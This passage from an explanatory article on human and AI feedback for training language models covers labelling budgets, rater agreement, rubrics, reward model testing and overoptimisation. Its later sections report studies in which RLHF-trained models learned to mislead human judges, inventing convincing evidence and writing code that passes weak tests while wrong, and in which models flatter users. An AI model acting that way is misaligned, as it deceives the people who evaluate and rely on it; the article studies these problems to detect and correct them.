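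Bad working conditions may also make the data worse. Tired or hurried people tend to pick the first acceptable answer, or the same answer every time. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in feedback for reinforcement learning, but they cite survey research in which people's answers changed markedly towards the end of a long task. A buyer who saves money through lower pay or tighter deadlines could therefore lose some of the savings by having to discard careless labels.

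### Does labelling cost more than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that spending on labels in 2024 was 3.1 times the marginal cost of the computing used to train leading models. They divided the combined revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, by the computing costs of models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3.

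The ratio of the two totals is probably too high. The labelling total includes revenue from other work, such as Scale AI's work for self-driving car companies and the US government. The computing total covers only final training runs, and omits earlier experiments, failed runs and the cost of building data centres. The labelling total also leaves out labellers whom the laboratories employ directly, which lowers the ratio, but probably by less.

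Zhu and Kang also examine two individual models, but they had to assume a price of $100 for each training example. MiniMax-M1 learned from about 140,000 examples in a reinforcement learning run that cost about $500,000 in computing. At $100 each, the examples would cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL used 600 examples and $360 of computing, so its examples would cost about 167 times as much as the computing.

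The result depends on the assumed price per example. For MiniMax-M1, labels and computing would cost the same at $3.57 per example, which pays for about seven minutes of work at $30 an hour. Developers can also get many examples with checkable answers from existing collections or other models, without paying anyone to label them. The estimate supports the view that human data was a major expense in 2024, but it doesn't establish a precise ratio of labeling to computing costs. It is also a poor guide to 2026, because laboratories have since moved much more of their computing into reinforcement learning.

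### A budget for 50,000 comparisons

Suppose a team wants 50,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, with three raters judging each pair. Each judgement takes five minutes, and raters earn $30 an hour.

50,000 × 3 × 5 minutes = 750,000 minutes = 12,500 hours

12,500 hours × $30 = $375,000

Each judgement costs $2.50 and each pair costs $7.50. If the vendor keeps a third of what the buyer pays, the bill rises to $562,500. Physicists at $170 an hour would cost $2.1 million in wages alone.

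The work also has to fit the training schedule. To finish in six weeks, the team needs about 104 people working 20 hours a week. Fifty people would need more than 12 weeks, and by then the policy may have changed enough to make the early comparisons stale.

### Three labels on one pair, or one label on three pairs

Having three raters judge every pair triples the bill. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often they are wrong. If a rater is right with probability p, and either answer is equally likely to be the better one, the information in one label is

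1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.7 this is 0.12 bits. Labels on three different pairs therefore carry 0.36 bits in total.

If all three labels go to one pair, the majority is right when all three raters are right or exactly two of them are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The majority's choice is more reliable than one person's, but a label that is right 78.4% of the time carries only 0.25 bits. Recording only the majority's choice discards some information, because a 3–0 vote is stronger evidence than a 2–1 vote. Keeping the count raises the information to 0.31 bits, which is still less than three separate pairs provide.

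This favours collecting more pairs with one label each if new pairs cost nothing. If an expert has to write each prompt, repeating labels can be better value for money. With labels at $2.50, three votes per pair provide more information per dollar than one once a new pair costs more than about $0.70 to prepare, provided the software records the vote count. If it records only the majority, the threshold is about $2.10. The calculation ignores the value of variety. A reward model needs training data that covers many subjects and styles, which is a further reason to prefer new pairs.

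Repeated labels make more sense for a test set, where one wrong label can make a good model look bad. They also help a team find careless raters and unclear instructions. Even then, the third rater can't change the majority if the first two agree. If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, calling the third only when they disagree reduces the average from 3 labels per pair to 2.27 and the wages in the example from $375,000 to $283,750.

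### What 73% agreement means

Agreement between raters is easy to mistake for accuracy. Two people agree on a pair when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the rate of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.73 and solving gives p = (1 + √0.46) / 2, so each rater is right about 84% of the time. A perfect reward model would match an individual rater's choice that often, compared with 73% for two raters matching each other. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and its reward model predicted their choices 69.6% of the time. By this calculation, the reward model would have more room to improve than the three-point gap between those figures.

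Independence is a strong assumption, though. If both raters favour the longer answer, they can agree often and both be wrong. Pairs also differ in difficulty. Suppose everyone gets the easiest 46% of pairs right and chooses at random on the other 54%. Raters would again agree 73% of the time (0.46 + 0.54 / 2), but each would be right only 73% of the time, and even a perfect reward model couldn't predict their choices more often than that.

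Agreement can be much lower on open-ended work. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers and the freelancers they hired agreed on 46% of choices about summaries and 38% about sentiment. The researchers agreed with one another on only 60% of a small subset. People chose from four options, so guessing would have produced 25% agreement and the two-option formula doesn't apply. Low agreement can also reflect different values, which it would be a mistake to treat as noise.

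If difficulty varies as much as in the second example, extra labels are wasted on easy pairs and on pairs that labelers are equally likely to judge either way. A team can save money by finding the pairs in between and collecting extra labels only for those.

### Asking about the most informative cases

An agent usually produces far more behaviour than people can judge. In *active learning*, software chooses which cases to send to people. A common method, which Christiano and colleagues used with mixed results, sends people the pairs on which several reward models disagree. Suppose three models predict these chances that a person will prefer answer A:

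| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Expected information from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0.35 bits |

The last column is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the three models. All three models predict about 50% for the second pair, so neither answer would show which model is better. On the third pair, an answer would favour one model over another. Software that chose the pairs with average predictions closest to 50% would rate the second and third pairs as equally useful.

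If active learning improved efficiency 2.6-fold, as in Lightman and colleagues' simulation, about 19,200 comparisons would replace the 50,000 in the budget above, and wages would fall to $144,000. But informative pairs are often hard for people to judge too. If each judgement took ten minutes instead of five, wages would be $288,000, and more errors could cancel the remaining saving.

The method also depends on the models disagreeing where they are wrong. If three reward models have all learned to favour length, they will all give a long, bad answer a high score, and the software won't select it for human feedback. A sensible team therefore spends part of its budget on random pairs. It also needs random pairs for testing, because a set made up mostly of hard cases doesn't represent ordinary use.

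Active learning leaves the act of judging entirely to people. They judge fewer cases, but those cases take more concentration.

### Letting a model judge

AI feedback replaces most of the human judgements. Engineers give a language model the prompt, two answers and a description of what makes an answer good, and record which answer it picks. These models often favour whichever answer comes first, so engineers can run each comparison in both orders and discard contradictory results.

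If a judgement uses 3,000 tokens at $10 per million, it costs three cents, and judging all 50,000 pairs in both orders costs $3,000, less than 1% of the human wages. The judgements also arrive within hours, so the team can judge the current policy's outputs instead of relying on old labels.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's choices. The model chose the less harmful of two answers based on a written principle. The researchers still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

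*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared AI feedback with human feedback. People preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI feedback to the starting model's summaries 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human feedback. In a test of harmless dialogue, the policy trained on AI feedback gave harmless replies 88% of the time, and the one trained on human feedback did so 76% of the time. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

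These results are good evidence that a capable model can replace human raters on tasks it handles well, but not that it can do so everywhere, because summaries and obvious harms are both fairly easy for a language model to judge. A model's errors are also less likely than human raters' errors to cancel out. More labels will average out human mistakes if they are unrelated, but if a model always rates confident answers higher, 50,000 more of its labels will only reinforce that bias in the reward model.

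According to Lambert, many new teams avoid the expense of human data by using AI feedback or a ready-made reward model.

People still have to write the principles and check the judge. Checking it on a random sample of 1,000 pairs, with three human labels each, would cost $7,500 in the example. If the judge agreed with the human majority on 80% of the pairs, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a poor judge, but the check could still miss a problem that affects only one in a hundred requests.

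### Sending the hard cases to people

If a model judges most pairs well and a few badly, a developer can combine its judgements with human ones. The difficulty is finding the bad judgements without asking a person about every pair.

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed a way to choose which pairs people should label and which to leave to an AI. They collected about 10,000 pairs with both human and AI labels, then trained reward models on different mixtures of the two. They used the results to train another model to predict how well a reward model would perform, based on which kinds of pair had human labels. They could then search for a mixture with high predicted performance.

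The chosen mixtures produced reward models that did 7% to 13% better on RewardBench, a standard test, than models trained on only human or only AI labels. The method also worked on datasets it wasn't trained on. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns. Perhaps the AI judge could already handle simple prompts, and people were no more reliable than the AI on the hardest ones. But a team has to pay for a large set of examples labeled by both people and AI before it can learn its own routing rule, so it saves money only if it can reuse that rule or borrow another team's.

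*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) needs less preparation. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. For each pair, the software then calculates

gap = score of the answer the AI preferred − score of the answer it rejected

Suppose the AI preferred a condolence letter that the reward model scores at 2.1 to one that it scores at 0.3. The gap of +1.8 means the label fits the pattern of the AI's choices. In another pair, the AI preferred a letter that scores 0.4 to one that scores 1.2, so the gap is −0.8. This label contradicts the pattern and is more likely to be a mistake, so a person checks it. The software keeps the labels that seem reliable, adds the human corrections, retrains the reward model and repeats the search.

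On two public datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries, the method matched the results of training on full human labels with 6% to 7% of the human effort. In the budget example, that would mean 3,000 to 3,500 pairs and $22,500 to $26,250 in wages.

This works well for inconsistent mistakes, but it can miss consistent ones. If the AI always picks letters with more adjectives, the reward model will learn to score them higher too, and the gap will be large and positive on exactly the pairs where both are wrong. People therefore need to check a random sample of the confident labels as well. The pairs left for them are also harder on average, because the software has already handled the easy ones.

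### Writing the standard once

Experts can also write down how to judge an answer and leave the judging to a model. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one prompt, each worth a number of points. For the condolence letter it might be:

- names the person who died: +4
- offers specific help: +3
- stays under 150 words: +1
- makes light of the death: −5

A model checks each item, and software divides the points earned by the maximum of 8. A short letter that names the person but begins "At least she lived a long life" gets 4 + 1 − 5 = 0. Without that opening, it gets 5/8, or 0.63. Unlike a single overall score, the individual checks show which criterion lowered the letter's score.

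A rubric saves money when it is reused. One that takes an expert three hours to write at $100 an hour costs $300, far more than a comparison. But if training samples 16 answers to the prompt on each of 20 passes, the rubric scores 320 answers at about $0.94 each, plus the cost of running the judge. Leaving out the judge, the rubric breaks even after 120 answers compared with paying $2.50 for every judgement.

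*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) applied this design to medicine. The researchers worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The resulting test contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 different criteria, and GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each criterion. On a set of criteria that physicians had also checked, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers did not train a model on HealthBench.

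In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI used rubrics for training and saved more expert time by having a language model write each rubric from a reference answer. A judge scored the policy's attempts, and the scores were used to update the policy with GRPO. On 1,000 HealthBench questions, the best version scored up to 28% higher, in relative terms, than training in which the judge gave each answer an overall mark without a rubric. Showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score worked better than adding up the items by formula. Rubrics written without a reference answer were less useful, which suggests that expert knowledge still mattered even though no expert wrote the criteria. Scale AI sells expert data, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is a reasonable test of it.

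A rubric covers only what its writer anticipated. A policy might learn to name the dead person in every sentence, or offer specific help that nobody could want. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to update the rubric during training. A language model compares answers from the current policy with those from a reference policy and adds criteria for differences the rubric misses. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. People still have to decide whether a new criterion describes something they care about.

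By 2026, rubrics, or detailed criteria for good work, had become a large part of the market for human data. Dzieza's investigation, extracted by beSpacific, describes AI companies together paying professionals billions of dollars for them. The tasks have also grown. 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) reports that Handshake, a student recruitment company, now finds experienced professionals, recreates the files and software they use, and designs tasks with scoring rules for agents to practise on. A task might reproduce part of a petroleum engineer's day.

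Handshake's AI business reached about $1 billion a year in revenue, of which 60% to 70% went to experts. The company is developing an automatic grader called Gandalf to reduce the human work, but its chief executive expects demand for experts to keep growing because each new generation of models needs harder tasks.

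## Checking that the signal reflects human judgement

Even when people give good judgements, a model may not learn what they meant. The reward model may predict people's choices badly or for the wrong reasons, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors, and people may approve answers that are wrong. Testing the reward model costs little compared with training a policy, so a team should do it first.

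### Predicting choices the reward model hasn't seen

The basic test is to hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the reward model predicts the person's choice. Human disagreement limits this score. When two raters agree on 73% of pairs, even a perfect reward model would match one rater's choices only 73% to 84% of the time.

Clearer instructions can raise this limit. When researchers improved the annotator instructions for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images, the rate at which all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%.

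An overall score can also hide poor agreement with human judgement in one subject. In *DualEval* (2026), a publicly available reward model predicted which response people preferred in 71% of maths pairs but only 57% of coding pairs. With 195 coding pairs, the margin of error is seven points, so the coding result was barely distinguishable from guessing. A team that finds such a gap should collect more comparisons in the weaker subject before training on that subject.

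Teams that use a ready-made reward model often choose it by its score on a public test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents one such test, built from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six subjects, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The sixth covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring some right answers over others. The best model averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u".

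The score predicted performance better in some uses than in others. Across 113 reward models, it had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the model picked the best of 16 answers. In PPO training, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some with higher scores produced worse policies, mainly because they came from a different base model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. A public test is therefore useful for rejecting poor reward models. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the top-scoring model's training recipe to the team's own model instead of using the top-scoring model itself.

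### Testing for length, style and flattery

A reward model can also predict choices well for a bad reason, such as counting words. To find such shortcuts, a team can change one feature of an answer and see whether the score moves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to make an answer vaguer, then to make the vague version specific again at roughly the same length. Comparing the scores of the two rewrites tests whether the reward model favours vagueness, with little effect from length. The same approach works for jargon or formatting. A condolence letter shouldn't score higher after someone turns it into bullet points. If it does, the team can add comparisons to the training data in which the plain version wins. RM-Bench, a public test described in *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), checks whether reward models detect small changes in content and whether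 style affects their scores.

Flattery is harder to remove because people may reward it themselves. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) fitted a model to predict which of two answers people had chosen, using features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. It was right on 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, though people also favoured truthful answers. According to *PARROT* (2025), agreeing with the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6%.

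However, agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases in three collections of human comparisons. HH-RLHF contains choices by Anthropic's crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

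| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Wrong, about moral or personal matters | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In two of the three datasets, the preference for agreement was stronger for correct factual claims than for wrong moral ones, which weakens the idea that human feedback generally teaches flattery. Chatbot Arena is a clear exception. A team should therefore measure its own data separately for claims that users got right and wrong, then give more weight to comparisons in which the better answer corrects the user. Even data full of correct claims could teach a reward model to always reward agreement. A language model did the grading, though it matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test cases.

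AI judges can also introduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values likely to encourage it, such as supportiveness, and trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either stressed or played down those values. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about three points. That is a small effect for values chosen to encourage flattery, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. Putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points across 14 models, with no further training. A team whose product stores information about its users therefore needs to repeat the flattery test with that information included.

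### Two groups and one score

A reward model can match most people's choices and still serve some users badly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from rich families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States.

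Suppose 80% of the students using a model are rich, and an answer is 1 point better for them if it leaves out grants. For the other 20%, the answer is 10 points better if it includes them. Including grants raises the average by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points and lowers it by 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so it is the better policy. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving them out, and the Bradley-Terry model converts this into a reward gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 in favour of the worse answer. The gap would be the same if including grants were worth 1,000 points to the poorer students, because a comparison records only which answer a person prefers.

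The researchers use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income, mood or reading of the instructions. They prove that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

Scoring each response by its average win rate against the others can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three condolence letters in the order formal, warm, religious, and 40% rank them warm, religious, formal. The formal letter beats each of the others 60% of the time. The warm letter beats the formal one 40% of the time and the religious one every time, so its average is 70% and it gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the formal letter. Without the religious letter, the formal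 one would win. The first group could also make the formal letter win by falsely ranking the religious letter above the warm one, which would lower the warm letter's average to 40%.

Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people wouldn't solve any of this. One remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text itself explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, so researchers could detect the conflict from the drop without anyone labelling it.

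The predicted range can also make training more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Using a score near the bottom of the range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. But scoring answers this way gives a lot of influence to whoever dislikes an answer most, which isn't always fair.

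It is worth paying several people to judge some of the same pairs because this makes disagreement easier to see, even though labelling each pair once usually gives more information for the money. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that raters often split into clusters or opposing camps instead of scattering around an average. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of votes for each answer. If the camps match groups of users, the team can report results for each group and let the chatbot ask about relevant circumstances, such as whether a student needs financial help.

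### Finding the peak during training

Once training starts, the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, as it did when the condolence letters grew too long. Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Real people would have had to provide too many labels, so a six-billion-parameter reward model took their place. Its scores counted as the truth, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. When the researchers trained policies against the smaller models with PPO, the true reward followed

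true reward = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The number α governs the early gains, and β governs how quickly errors eat into them. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

At the peak the slope, α − β − β ln d, is zero, which gives

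d = exp(α/β − 1)

For these values, the peak is at exp(1.5) = 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 20. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which can move the peak much further out. At β = 0.3, it would come at a KL divergence of 106. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off in these experiments. It had much the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings. Their formula predicts better results from training in rounds. Four rounds of distance 2, each with a newly trained reward model, would yield 4 × 1.45 = 5.8, compared with 1.35 for a single run of distance 8. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which the researchers didn't test.

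Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for true reward. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

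√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The limit should therefore rise with the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 50,000 comparisons to 500,000 raises that logarithm from 10.8 to 13.1, which justifies a slightly higher limit but increases the possible gain by only about 10%. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very closely. It leaves out a constant that depends on the task, so a team can use it to adjust a limit that already works but not to choose the first one.

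Nobody can observe the true reward in a real training run, so a team should save copies of the policy at several distances from the starting model and have people compare each copy's answers with the starting model's. With 400 comparisons per copy, the margin of error is about five percentage points. If people's preference for the new answers falls while the reward model's score rises, the team should return to the copy people liked best and collect new labels, since the old ones are probably out of date.

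### When people approve wrong answers

Human comparisons are a good check only if people can recognise the better answer. Both studies that used a large reward model as the source of truth left this problem out. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using real people and tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a 5,000-token passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements. Each group judged answers to 250 questions without knowing which answers came from before PPO training and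 which came from after.

For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
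|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before training. With the first reward, readers' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, and even faulty ones could pass all the tests the students wrote.

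Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. However, the models were small by current standards, and the programming result comes from only ten students.

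User satisfaction can also rise as a model becomes less honest. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%, but it increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. A flattering model could therefore score very highly in a user survey, much as GPT-4o did in live trials.

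A better test uses questions with known answers. The team collects wrong answers from the model before and after training, mixes them with right ones, and measures what share of the wrong ones people approve. If that share rises after training, higher approval is no longer evidence of a better model.

### Helping people judge

The readers used their full three minutes, so more time might have helped, but Wen and colleagues didn't test whether longer checks of the finished model would have caught its errors. The judgements behind the first reward for the reading task came from people with no time limit, and the policy trained on them still misled others. The programming students were also misled, even though they could run the code.

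The evidence for and against AI assistance is clearer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual errors. An AI checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. When the researchers let it decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the remaining 280, accuracy rose to 89.3%. Showing those people the web evidence the AI had found raised accuracy to 91.3%.

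Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as its evidence was less useful than showing the evidence alone. Evidence alone raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not reduce it on the others. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the AI was right but reduced it significantly when the AI was wrong, so the overall gain disappeared.

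The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, the accuracy of unassisted raters from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A team should keep some raters working without assistance so it can tell when the assistant stops being useful.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried to extend this approach to subjects including science questions, long documents and spotting deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the best combination with human raters reached 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. The AI's confidence didn't identify those items well, and on deception it did no better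 than chance.

When people saw the AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, their accuracy rose by 17 points if the AI's first choice was right. If the first choice was wrong, accuracy rose by five points, which could have been due to chance. Breaking questions into parts helped with long documents but failed for detecting deception. For example, given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

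Results were better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people checked whether court cases met a set of requirements. Assisted reviewers followed some bad recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. But the AI was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where the AI is the weaker judge.

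The case for expert audits rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Xu and colleagues used only lay raters, and Wen's team didn't compare raters of different ability. Still, a small audit can correct a misleading approval rate. Suppose ordinary raters approve 80% of a model's answers. Specialists with plenty of time check a random sample and find that 25% of the approved answers are wrong and 10% of the rejected ones are right. The true success rate is then about

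0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 62%

The sample has to be random because neither the raters' approval nor the AI's confidence reliably shows where the mistakes are. The specialists should reach their own verdicts before seeing anyone else's, including the AI's.
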